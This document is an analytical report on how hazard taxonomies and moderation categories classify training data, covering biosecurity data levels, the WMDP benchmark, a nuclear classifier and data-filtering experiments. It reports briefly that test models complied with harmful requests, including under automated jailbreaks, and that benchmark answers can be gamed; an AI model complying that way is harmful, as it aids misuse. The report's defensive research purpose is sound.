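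This argument is weaker against filtering training data, because scientists can still publish and read a paper that a developer leaves out. They lose only the use of a model that has learned from it, though that loss will grow as scientists rely more on AI. The committee's warning about vague categories still applies, because a developer with an unclear definition is likely to remove too much, too little or both.

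Export controls cover information as well as goods, but they exempt most of what is on the internet. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) includes "technology", which it defines as the specific information that somebody needs to develop, produce or use a product. This can be a blueprint, a manual or spoken advice. The controls do not apply to three kinds of information:

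- information "in the public domain", meaning that people can pass it on freely (copyright does not count as a restriction);
- basic scientific research, which aims mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles and not at a practical goal;
- the minimum that an inventor has to disclose to apply for a patent.

National rules follow the same pattern. The Australian Government's *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2021* (2021) exempts public information and basic research even when the subject is nuclear technology.

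The exemption for public information makes sense for exports, because refusing a licence for a page that anyone can read online would inconvenience the applicant and protect nobody. But a developer who used export-control rules to filter training data copied from the public web would remove almost nothing, since nearly all of it would be exempt.

Public information can be dangerous in training data, because a model can put together facts that an attacker would struggle to find and combine. The MLCommons chatbot standard has a rule against putting together such facts about weapons, but the export rules have no corresponding provision.

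### Biosecurity Data Levels

A few researchers have written hazard taxonomies specifically for AI. The most detailed one for biological data is in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026). Bloomfield and colleagues note that more than a hundred researchers had endorsed controls on biological data at a conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar meeting, where geneticists agreed on early safety rules for their field. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which sort data by what an AI model could learn from it. These levels are unrelated to the biosafety levels that laboratories use.

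| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below; this includes the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross into humans, infect new species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Proof of identity |
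| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist medical treatment | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | How variants of viruses from families likely to cause human pandemics could spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural viruses | Screening in advance |

The properties in the upper levels largely match the experimental outcomes listed in American research policies. Bloomfield and colleagues adapted the policies' categories of experiment to classify data, and they acknowledge the resemblance.

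BDL-1 consists mainly of genetic sequences and protein structures. The higher levels add functional data, such as how well a virus attaches to human cells or spreads between animals. Controls become stricter at each level. At BDL-1, the data provider would log who used the data and watch for unusual downloads. At BDL-3 and BDL-4, scientists would analyse the data inside a secure computer system and could take out only results that had passed a check. They could not take out the weights of any model they trained there on highly hazardous data.

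Bloomfield and colleagues cite two models as evidence that withholding data limits what a model can do. ESM3, a model trained on proteins, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the model was poor at predicting how mutations in human viruses would affect the viruses' fitness, roughly how well they function and reproduce.

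Some of the same researchers then did the reverse experiment. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from human-infecting viruses and found that it became better at predicting unseen sequences of this kind, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus could escape immunity. Together, the results are good evidence that training a model on viral data gives it virus-related abilities.

These three results are weaker evidence for the ranking because they all involve broad collections of viral proteins or sequences, which belong mainly in BDL-1, and none compares one level with another. The result on immune escape counts somewhat against the ranking. Immune evasion is a BDL-3 ability, yet the model improved at predicting it after training on sequences, without the functional data that the higher levels are supposed to protect.

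Bloomfield and colleagues' scheme assumes that data gives a model abilities closely related to the information in the data. They expect functional data to matter most because a virus's behaviour inside a cell or an animal is hard to predict from its genes alone. But they point out that several existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can generalise well enough from plentiful, simple data, the scheme's levels would need revision. They describe the scheme as a vocabulary and a set of hypotheses, and call for experiments that train models with and without particular datasets.

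Bloomfield and colleagues define BDL-1 to BDL-4 using the phrase "reasonably anticipated", even though they criticise American research policy for asking scientists to apply the same phrase, which they consider too vague. They want an independent board of experts to replace this phrase with objective rules specifying which families of virus, types of data and quantities belong in each level. Scientists could appeal against the board's decisions.

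They also make an exception for significant outbreaks, when policymakers should lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen because sharing the data quickly can save lives. The same file could therefore be restricted one month and open the next. This makes sense for public health but complicates things for AI developers, since a model trained during an outbreak would keep what it had learned after the restrictions returned.

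The scheme would be of limited use for filtering text for a chatbot. It applies only to newly created data, so existing public databases would stay as they are. The examples at each level are sequences, structures and laboratory measurements, the data that specialised biology models learn from. A paper that explains a difficult laboratory technique in plain English does not match any of them. Whether to restrict biological data at all is also disputed.

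### Six topics for testing a language model

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote a scheme for language models in *The WMDP Benchmark*, whose initials stand for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It is a test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Developers use it to estimate how much hazardous knowledge a model has, and to check whether an attempt to remove that knowledge has worked. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions on six topics:

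- bioweapons and bioterrorism, including past weapons programmes;
- reverse genetics and easy editing, which are methods of producing or altering viruses from their genetic code;
- enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, the subject of the American research policies;
- viral vectors, which are viruses that scientists use to carry genes into cells;
- dual-use virology, meaning general research on viruses that somebody could misuse;
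- expanding access, meaning developments that put dangerous work within reach of more people.

Only one of these topics is mainly about making a pathogen more dangerous. Several concern techniques, and the last concerns who can use them. Practical know-how matters more when assessing a chatbot's risks than when reviewing a grant proposal. An official reviewing a proposal can usually assume that the applicant knows how to do the experiment, but someone assessing a chatbot has to consider what a less skilled person would learn from it.

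Li and colleagues wrote the WMDP-Bio test about proxy knowledge, which is safer knowledge closely related to the hazardous kind, because they could not publish dangerous questions. They also removed sensitive and export-controlled information before releasing it. A model that does badly on the test probably lacks the more dangerous knowledge too, but a high score may only mean that the model has learned a lot of ordinary virology. Multiple-choice questions also cannot show whether a model could guide somebody through months of laboratory work.

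The six topics are a better starting point for a text filter than a list of pathogens, but they are too broad to use as the filter itself. Viral vectors are essential to gene therapy and some vaccines, so a developer who removed every document about them would also remove a great deal of medical knowledge. Researchers, including O'Brien and colleagues, have since used WMDP-Bio to check what models know after filtering.

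More than half of the WMDP questions are about cybersecurity, which none of the older schemes described here covers. None of the questions are about nuclear weapons.

### A nuclear classifier

Dangerous nuclear knowledge is hard for AI developers to recognise because the people who know which details matter may not be allowed to disclose them. Anthropic worked on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the two had built a classifier to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones.

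The NNSA drew up a list of indicators that distinguish attempts to develop a weapon from ordinary discussion of nuclear power, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that let it share the indicators with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic used them to build its classifier, then tested it on artificial conversations to avoid giving the agency real user conversations. In early tests, the classifier was 96 percent accurate.

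Anthropic then began using it on conversations with Claude. It wrongly flagged some about news from the Middle East, where events had made nuclear weapons a common topic. Reviewing flagged conversations together helped the company recognise these as harmless.

This arrangement avoids the main difficulty with Restricted Data. The government's experts could describe the indicators without revealing the secrets, and Anthropic could use them without knowing exactly why each one mattered. But the indicators are not public, so outside researchers can't check whether they are too broad or too narrow.

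The classifier also judges conversations, which contain evidence of a user's intent that documents lack. For example, a user may keep returning to the same technical obstacle, or ignore the safer explanation and ask for the next step. To filter documents, the NNSA's experts would need to provide different indicators, based on what a model could learn from a text regardless of who later asks about it.

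## Where do the two kinds of category disagree about a document?

A moderation category and a hazard taxonomy can both cover weapons but classify the same document differently. The table shows how both kinds of scheme classify eight documents, identified only by type.

The AILuminate column treats each document as though a chatbot had written it in answer to a neutral question. This goes beyond the standard's intended use, because MLCommons wrote it for responses. Ghosh and colleagues let annotators use the prompt as evidence of the user's intent, but a web page has no prompt. The second column assumes a classifier built on Jigsaw's definition of a toxic comment. The third asks whether a document reports work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes in the U.S. Government research policy of July 2026, such as making a pathogen resistant to drugs. The last uses the Biosecurity Data Levels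 (BDLs) that Bloomfield and colleagues propose.

All the entries are the author's readings of the published wording. None of the organisations concerned has classified these documents, and a careful reader could dispute several entries.

| Document | AILuminate wording | Toxicity filter | Research-policy outcomes | Biosecurity Data Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to bomb a school | Unacceptable | Probably removes | None | Does not apply |
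| News report of a chemical attack | Acceptable | Probably keeps, unless it quotes abuse | None | Does not apply |
| History of a state weapons programme | Acceptable, unless it gives obscure technical detail | Keeps | None, unless it reports such an experiment | Does not apply |
| Undergraduate microbiology text | Acceptable on weapons; may break the rule on medical advice | Keeps | None | BDL-0 |
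| Virology methods paper | Unclear; depends on "enable" | Keeps | Only if the work could lead to a listed outcome | BDL-0 |
| Table linking viral variants to measured traits | Acceptable | Keeps | Likely, if scientists made the variants more dangerous | BDL-3 or BDL-4 for viruses that infect humans |
| Software vulnerability report | Unclear; depends on "enable" | Keeps | None | Does not apply |
| Post praising a mass killer | Unacceptable if it encourages imitation | Probably removes | None | Does not apply |

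No document in the table clearly fails under both kinds of scheme. The moderation categories cover the threat and the post about the killer, but the biological schemes don't. The biological schemes cover the data table and perhaps the methods paper, both of which a toxicity filter would keep.

### Stance and content

The moderation categories sort the threat and the praise correctly. Both documents are objectionable because of their writers' attitude to violence, which a reviewer can see in the words. Facebook's old checklist for recognising threats would work well on a threat to bomb a school. A developer who wants a model that doesn't threaten people or admire murderers needs categories like these. They may also matter for catastrophic risk, since a mass killing requires someone who wants to commit it as well as the means.

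AILuminate lists threats under nonviolent crimes, so a developer who filtered only for its physical hazards might keep the bomb threat. In the trial version of the standard, "endorse" had an unusual meaning that didn't cover admiration alone, so the post about the killer would count as endorsement only if it encouraged the crime by implying that other people should do the same.

It is harder to judge whether a page promotes a harm or merely discusses it when the writer is reporting someone else's words. Mendu and colleagues found this with HarmFormer, their classifier for making that distinction. They checked it against grades from the larger model that had labelled its training examples. By those grades, 59 percent of the pages that HarmFormer flagged for promoting hate or violence were flagged correctly, and it found only 44 percent of the pages it should have flagged. For sexual content,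 the figures were 92 and 88 percent. Most of its false positives were pages that simply reported an incident. Such a classifier might therefore wrongly remove a news story about a chemical attack that quotes the attackers' statement.

These mistakes could remove a lot of journalism and history from a developer's training data. Pages that discuss a harm neutrally made up between 3.4 and 10.6 percent of the web datasets that Mendu and colleagues examined.

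Stance doesn't help with the methods paper or the data table, whose writers take no position on violence. It can also draw attention to the wrong part of a document. Suppose an extremist's manual urges readers to kill and gives working instructions. A toxicity filter may well remove it, and the developer will be better off. But if somebody copies the instructions to another page without the ranting, the filter will keep that page, and a model can still learn the instructions from it.

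Hazard taxonomies have the opposite weakness, because they classify work by what it achieves. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory that did the same experiment would get the same classification. The U.S. Government policy accounts for this by directing officials to weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm to society. Someone sorting web pages would find that hard, because the benefit of a page depends on who later learns from it.

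### Common and scarce knowledge

An undergraduate microbiology textbook and a virology methods paper may share much of their vocabulary, but anybody can get the textbook from a university library, while the paper may explain something that only a few laboratories know how to do. AILuminate handles this difference better than a toxicity filter because it allows common knowledge, so an annotator could easily accept the textbook.

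AILuminate also requires a chatbot to add a disclaimer to medical advice, and a textbook chapter on treating infections may not have one. Read literally, the standard would reject the chapter for telling students which antibiotic to use, but accept the table of viral traits. MLCommons surely didn't intend this. The rule is sensible for a chatbot talking to a sick person, but it can misclassify documents when a developer applies it to training data.

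To classify the methods paper, the annotator would have to know what virologists commonly know. A classifier could instead learn the boundary from examples. The makers of the WMDP test also released about 20,000 scientific papers labelled as containing proxy knowledge for biological risk, along with about 60,000 papers on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues relied heavily on both sets in their filtering work. A classifier trained on them could separate a specialist paper from a general one without a written rule. But it would probably flag a lot of ordinary virology, because the labelled papers contain only proxy knowledge.

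The research policy does not consider how scarce the knowledge is. An experiment that makes a pathogen more dangerous counts as dangerous gain-of-function research even when another laboratory has already published the same result. This is reasonable for experiments, because the second laboratory could also have an accident with the pathogen, but whether the knowledge is already widespread matters much more for training data.

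A book on the history of a weapons programme could be classified either way. Most of it would be about politicians, budgets and factories, and readers can find the outline in an encyclopedia. But an appendix that reproduces production records might contain details that weapon-makers elsewhere lack. An annotator who recognised what the appendix was would flag it under AILuminate's wording. A filter that scores the whole book at once might miss it, because a few technical pages would have little effect on the score.

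### Scale and stage

AILuminate groups harms of very different severity in the same category. Its violent crimes category ranges from assault and cruelty to animals up to terrorism and genocide. This works for testing a chatbot, because a response that encourages any of these crimes should fail. But a developer who used the category to find training documents relevant to mass casualties would also pick out many pages about lesser violence, such as bar fights.

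The biological schemes include the scale of harm in their definitions. The research policy applies only where the work could have "significant negative societal consequences", and the BDLs rise with a virus family's capacity to cause a pandemic. The bomb threat might endanger hundreds of people, but a model trained on it would learn nothing about how to kill thousands, so anyone using these schemes to sort the eight documents would not flag it.

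It is often impossible to judge the scale of potential harm from a document's text alone. A report on a flaw in an obscure photo editor may look just like a report on a flaw in software that runs hospitals. The damage an attacker could do depends on how many organisations use the software and how many have installed the fix, and both numbers change after the report appears. An old report on a flaw that everyone has fixed could still teach a model to recognise the same kind of mistake in another program.

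The schemes also cover different stages of making and using a weapon, which are roughly choosing a design, obtaining materials, producing the weapon and delivering it. AILuminate's weapons rule forbids help with the "creation" of a weapon, while help with using one would presumably count as enabling a violent crime. The research policy mostly covers altering an agent, though it includes making one easier to spread. The BDLs concern what a model could learn about a virus's traits, which matters most when somebody is choosing or designing an agent.

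Knowing the stage helps a developer decide what is worth removing. If would-be attackers can easily find a design but nearly always fail in production, a paper on practical technique may be more useful to them than a paper on a deadlier variant. None of the schemes in the table identifies which stage is hardest. A developer would need to ask specialists in each kind of weapon, and the answer might change as laboratory equipment improves.

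### Prose and raw data

The sharpest disagreement in the table is over the data linking viral variants to measured traits. A toxicity filter would find no offensive words in the data, and an AILuminate annotator would see numbers that don't obviously enable anything. Bloomfield and colleagues list "transmission rate data linked to viral variants" as an example for BDL-3, the second-highest level. If the data cover variants of a potential pandemic virus that spread better than the known natural ones, they belong in BDL-4.

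The disagreement is reversed for the methods paper. Someone applying AILuminate would at least have reason to ask whether the paper's contents would enable somebody to make a weapon. The BDLs put the paper in the unrestricted level because it is prose.

The right classification depends partly on which model will be trained on the document. A specialised biology model could learn from the data table how changes in a virus affect its behaviour, but would gain nothing from a paragraph about laboratory technique. A chatbot might learn little from columns of measurements, though the paragraph could teach it to explain the technique to a beginner. A company that trains both kinds of model would have reason to filter their training data differently.

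Scientific publishing makes this hard because one article often includes both kinds of material. A developer who removed the data file but kept the article would still have the explanation of how the scientists got the data. The research policy suggests that journals consider a stricter review than usual for manuscripts describing research that might have a dangerous outcome. Under the policy, scientists should also describe the precautions they took if a journal asks. An editor can discuss a difficult passage with its author before publication, which a company collecting published papers from the web cannot do.

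### Many harmless documents

All of these schemes are hard to apply when the danger comes from several documents together. A developer might remove every page that states a hazardous fact and still leave indirect evidence of it elsewhere, for example in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) used harmless facts to test whether a model can piece such evidence together.

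In one experiment, the researchers gave five real cities made-up names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on about 5,000 statements about each city, giving its distance and direction from places at least 2,000 kilometres away. They slightly altered the distances so that the model couldn't simply match figures it had memorised. No statement named the hidden city or its country.

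The researchers then asked the model which city it was, what country it was in and what people ate there. The model often answered correctly without working through the distances in writing, and it consistently did better than the comparison used to rule out lucky guesses. In other experiments, models trained only on the results of coin flips could tell whether a coin was biased, and models trained on the inputs and outputs of a function could write down the function.

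The models seem to have inferred these facts during training. GPT-3.5 did worse on all five kinds of task when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of training it on them. Developers may therefore be unable to prevent such inferences by monitoring what users paste into a conversation.

The experiments fall far short of showing that a model could learn to make a weapon this way. The researchers chose tasks that would show the effect, and they gave the model thousands of tidy statements about one simple fact, whereas evidence on the web is scattered and some of it is wrong. Even with tidy data, the models were unreliable and failed to learn some of the functions. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on each of the four tasks where the researchers compared them, and both are now old models. Today's models may well be better at this.

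Suppose ten web pages each describe one ordinary laboratory step, and the ten steps together would help somebody make a weapon. A toxicity filter would keep every page, and an AILuminate annotator would accept each one as common knowledge. The AILuminate standard's rule against combining information into a plan applies only to a model's eventual answer.

The research policy works a little better in its own setting, where a scientist must assess a whole proposal, including what its experiments might achieve together, and keep reassessing the work as it proceeds. But ten pages written by ten strangers don't form a single proposal, and nobody is responsible for considering what they add up to.

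Bloomfield and colleagues come closest to addressing the risk from combined data. A single viral sequence would teach a model very little, but BDL-1 restricts such sequences because a model could learn general patterns from many of them. They also suggest that data providers monitor users for unusual combinations of datasets. Both ideas apply only to viruses and depend on someone controlling access to the data. A developer with a copy of the public web has no download records to inspect and no list of worrying combinations.

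A developer could remove the ordinary steps as well. That would protect against some combinations, but students and medical researchers use the same protocols every day, and a model without them would be much less useful to biologists. The developer would also have to guess which ordinary steps matter, since almost any laboratory technique could be part of something dangerous.

### Why cyber skill may escape document categories

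For cyberattacks, the harmless documents may include most writing about programming. A software vulnerability is usually a mistake that lets an attacker make a program do something its makers never intended. Finding one requires reading code closely and working out what it will actually do. Programmers need the same skill to fix ordinary bugs, and they learn it from manuals, other people's code and technical forums. A model could learn it from the same sources without reading any vulnerability reports.

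Anthropic calls Claude Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity "a direct result" of its broader ability to understand and modify complex software. The company first offered the model only to selected organisations that defend important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that it outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, which was only two months old, on a broad range of tests. That fits the idea that its security skills improved along with its other abilities, though it doesn't prove it.

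The British government's AI Security Institute was more cautious in explaining why OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also did well at cyber tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute as saying that further increases in this ability could follow quickly if it is a by-product of gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) contradicts Anthropic's account, though it presents its own explanation as a suspicion. It suggests that most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. On this view, Mythos Preview was probably the first model that a company had seriously trained this way to carry out and defend against cyberattacks. Cyberattacks suit such training because a program can often check whether an attack worked.

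Either explanation would make it hard to limit cyber capability by sorting documents. If the skill comes from programming in general, the developer would have to remove text that nobody would call hazardous. If it comes from practice during post-training, the model acquires much of it after the documents have been filtered. In that case the developer could leave out the practice attacks, but that decision would not involve a document category.

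Security writing may still contribute something, and a comparison like the ones researchers have made in biology would show how much. Until someone makes that comparison with a large, capable model, nobody can say whether removing vulnerability reports would make a serious difference or only leave the model ignorant of some famous flaws.

Document categories can catch some narrow kinds of content, such as working attack code for a particular system or a list of stolen passwords. AILuminate handles the passwords well because its privacy category forbids giving out log-in credentials. These documents contain specific facts that a model could not work out from a programming manual, so removing the documents could keep those facts from an attacker.

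The vulnerability report is a harder case because defenders rely on published reports to repair their systems. The scheme of Mendu and colleagues keeps even a tutorial on ethical hacking. Anthropic has had the same trouble with safeguards on finished models. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that designing safeguards that are both strong and precise was a major challenge because cybersecurity has helpful and destructive uses.

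*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* proposes that a developer that keeps its weights private could give the public a model trained on filtered data, then train a copy of it further on the dual-use text for trusted users. In cybersecurity, the developer could hold back attack code and detailed accounts of how to exploit particular flaws from the public model's training data, but it could hardly hold back programming, which many of its customers are paying for.

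## Which kind of filtering removes dangerous knowledge from a model?

Comparing two category schemes on paper can show where they disagree about a document, but not how much the disagreement affects a model trained on millions of others. Measuring that effect requires filtering a collection, training a model on what remains and testing it. One group of researchers kept only text that they had scored as safe, and their model complied with more harmful requests. Another group removed hazardous biology, and their model showed much less knowledge of it. Concluding that hazard categories work and moderation categories don't requires some care, because the experiments also differ in many other ways.

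### Training only on safe text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to build safety into a model by changing the text it first learns from. They scored web pages from 0 (safest) to 5 (least safe), based on how suitable each page was for the general public, including children. Mild swearing scores 1, medical advice without a disclaimer 2, a brief mention of weapons 3, slurs or conspiracy theories 4, and hate speech or instructions for harmful acts 5. A courteous virology paper would probably score 0, unless the scorer mistook it for instructions for a harmful act.

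An OpenAI model scored a sample of pages, and the researchers used its scores to train a small classifier. They paired this classifier with a larger language model and took the higher of the two scores for each page, because they wanted to miss as little as possible. In a test on about 3,000 pages, the pair gave a score above 0 to roughly a quarter of the pages that the OpenAI model had considered completely safe. (Other models they tried for the job were worse. One gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.)

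The researchers then trained several models on different versions of the text. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They taught each one to chat and to refuse harmful requests, and nearly all the models then refused nearly all such requests. But refusals learned late in training often wear off when a model is trained on something else, so the researchers trained each model further on school mathematics before the final test. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model then complied with. From the third row on, each version adds something to the one above it.

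| Training text | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8 |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8 |
| Plus reworded versions of less safe pages | 33.6 |
| Plus examples of refusals | 25.1 |
| Plus moral education | 23.0 |

Filtering alone made the result slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it, and they conclude that "safety is not about censorship". The difference was only five percentage points between two small models, so it may be safer to say only that the filter didn't help. The researchers clearly improved the result, lowering the figure to about 8 percent, when they also marked unsafe passages in the training text and steered the finished model away from anything it associated with the mark.

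Rewording would be a poor way to deal with dangerous knowledge. The researchers had a language model rewrite unsafe pages as podcasts, textbook chapters or conversations between a parent and child, with instructions to remove or reword anything harmful but keep all the core ideas. That makes sense for a page about lynching, where the facts are worth knowing and the danger comes from the page's attitude. But a paper on a dangerous laboratory technique is dangerous because of its core ideas, which would be just as useful to a weapon-maker in a gentle tone.

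The test also had little to do with knowledge. Published examples of the harmful requests include a poem praising the Nazis, a campaign mocking overweight people and a false article about a president's drug habit. Writing a cruel poem takes no special knowledge. A language model judged whether each response was an instance of the forbidden behaviour, under rules that did not cover whether the information in it was correct. The models being tested also had very little knowledge. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, the unfiltered model scored 27.4 percent and the model trained only on safe pages scored 27.1 percent, while guessing scores 25 percent. With models this weak, the test could hardly show whether the filter had removed anything dangerous.

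### Report cards for training data

Maini and colleagues also want developers to publish a "data safety report card" with every dataset. The card would give the share of pages at each safety score and the frequency of certain phrases in 14 categories. The researchers took these categories from the trial version of the MLCommons chatbot standard and from JailbreakBench, a test of resistance to jailbreaks.

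Publishing such figures would improve on the vague sentence or two that most developers offer. But the choice of phrases limits what the card can show about weapons. The list for "Indiscriminate Weapons" has fifty phrases, including "nuclear weapon", "mass destruction" and "weaponized virus". A newspaper archive would contain many of these, while a collection of research papers on how viruses spread might contain hardly any, because virologists don't usually write in those terms.

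The card does somewhat better on hacking. Its "Code Interpreter Abuse" category includes terms that security specialists use, such as "buffer overflow" and "privilege escalation", so it would pick up technical writing as well as crime reports. It would be equally likely to pick up manuals written for defenders and for attackers.

The researchers checked the card against their own data and found fewer of the phrases in pages with lower safety scores. They also found that rewording unsafe pages made the phrases much less common. Since the rewording was supposed to preserve the information, a dataset's card could improve a lot while a model trained on the dataset learned the same facts.

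### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding harmful text, rather than removing it, might help, using models of about one billion parameters. (Kenneth Li, who led the work, is not the Li who led the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge.) Their clean text came from C4, the Google collection filtered with a list of rude words, and their toxic text came from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text constant, added enough 4chan text to make up 0 to 25 percent of the total in steps of five percentage points, and trained two models on each mixture.

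Their reasoning starts from how a model stores concepts. A concept such as toxicity seems to correspond to a direction in a space with many dimensions. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. The researchers measured the overlap, or entanglement, of a concept *i* as the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*, where each *v* is a vector of length one in the concept's direction. Entanglement is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

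The first experiment used a toy model that had to fit twelve features into four dimensions. When one feature was rare in the training data, it was badly entangled with the others. As examples of it were added, its entanglement fell towards the average for the rest. Toxicity may be like the rare feature in a model trained on clean text. If its direction overlaps with those of harmless concepts, suppressing it will damage them too.

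The larger models' results roughly fit this account. The table compares models trained on clean text with models trained on a mixture containing 10 percent 4chan text. The scores measure the toxicity of the models' responses to a standard set of prompts, from 0 to 100, and lower is better. "Steering" means adjusting a model's internal signals as it writes.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text | 10% 4chan |
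|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was ruder than the clean model. With any of the treatments it was more polite, though only slightly with an instruction or training on example answers. Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the 4chan model. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up around 10 percent of the training data, and it rose with larger shares. Li and colleagues warn that 25 percent is far too much for real use.

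Filtering out toxic text did affect the model's tendencies. In the first row, the raw model trained without toxic text was less toxic, as developers who filter for toxicity would expect. It lost this advantage only because the model trained with toxic text responded better to later treatment. Most developers do treat their models, so the later rows are the ones that matter to them in practice.

The researchers scored toxicity with Perspective, Jigsaw's tool for newspaper comments, so their results are about rudeness. They also tested the models with an automated jailbreaking method. Without steering, both models gave harmful answers to about 80 percent of requests. Strong steering lowered this to 46 percent for the clean model and 38.5 percent for the 4chan model. None of the tests measured dangerous knowledge, and an abusive politics forum probably contains little of it.

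### Removing hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues set out to remove facts instead of attitudes. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, more than twenty times as much text as was used for the 4chan models. The first 500 billion tokens came from the web. The remaining 50 billion, used in a second stage of training, were about half web pages and half selected material such as scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and worked instructions.

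To build a keyword list, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers that the makers of the WMDP test had labelled as proxy knowledge for biological weapons. They kept 6,178 terms. Their strictest filter deleted every document that contained at least two of these terms, with no further review. It removed 8.42 percent of the documents (about 35 million) in the first stage and 9.36 percent in the second.

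In less strict versions, a classifier reviewed the documents caught by the keyword list and returned some of them to the collection. This two-step process removed 4.96 percent of the documents in the second stage. The researchers trained every model on the same total amount of text, so a filtered model did not score worse merely because it was trained on less text.

The table gives the main results as percentages of correct answers. The biology questions come from WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25 percent. The last column averages four general tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

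| Filter | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Keyword list in both stages | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Keyword list, with classifier review in the second stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Keyword list with classifier review in both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

There are two biology columns because the original test is easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. When the researchers showed three other models only the answer options, all three chose correctly for 405 of the 1,273 questions. The first column excludes those 405 questions. For the second, the researchers gave their model questions without the options and calculated which of the four answers it assigned the highest probability.

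The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. With the options shown, they kept somewhat more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. They may have retained some of the knowledge, or just been good at eliminating implausible answers. To check whether the filter had made the models worse at taking tests, the researchers gave an unfiltered and a filtered model extra practice on multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about two points, so the gap between them remained.

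Another of their experiments gives a reason not to read too much into small changes in these scores. They rewrote biology papers to make them false and trained filtered models on the results, expecting the models to become even more ignorant, but the scores often went up. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

The scores on general tests are reassuring but imprecise. Two of the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one, mostly because of a single test of guessing the last word of a passage, and there is no obvious reason that removing virology would help with that. The strictest filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points.

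The unfiltered model also had limited knowledge of biology. It answered 43 percent of the first set of biology questions correctly, whereas Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model of similar size from 2024, answered 65 percent. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 percent on the full public test, to save the rest of their computing budget for filtering. (Pretraining all their models took a $476,000 contract.) The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep dangerous knowledge out of a fairly weak model, but a stronger model might infer more from the remaining data.

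The filter also removed far more than hazardous biology. It discarded a news item about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. The researchers think they removed many harmless documents, so their results support filtering broadly around a hazardous topic but are weaker evidence that anyone can remove only the hazardous material.

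### Facts in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well a filtered model can use facts in its prompt. They gave their models 1,000 questions that another language model had written from the abstracts of biology papers. An expert would know the answers, but a layman would need the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, so the filter had removed facts without removing the general skill of reading a scientific text.

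This matters more now that many chatbots can search the web. The researchers point out that anyone with a search tool could find the page without the model's help, so the model would add little. That is true of facts a layperson can understand once they find them, but it is less reassuring if the model can also explain a difficult page, answer questions about it and connect it with the next one.

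Circuit breaking, a method developers apply after pretraining, did better here. It scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, and models treated with it often failed to answer even when the abstract was in the prompt. Combining it with filtering gave broader protection than either method alone.

### The knowledge and propensity hypothesis

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that their success seemed to conflict with the other two studies. Maini and Li each explain their results by suggesting that a model has to see harmful text to handle it well, in which case removing hazardous biology should have backfired too. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering can suppress exact knowledge but not propensities. If so, the explanation from Maini and Li would apply only to propensities, which would resolve the conflict.

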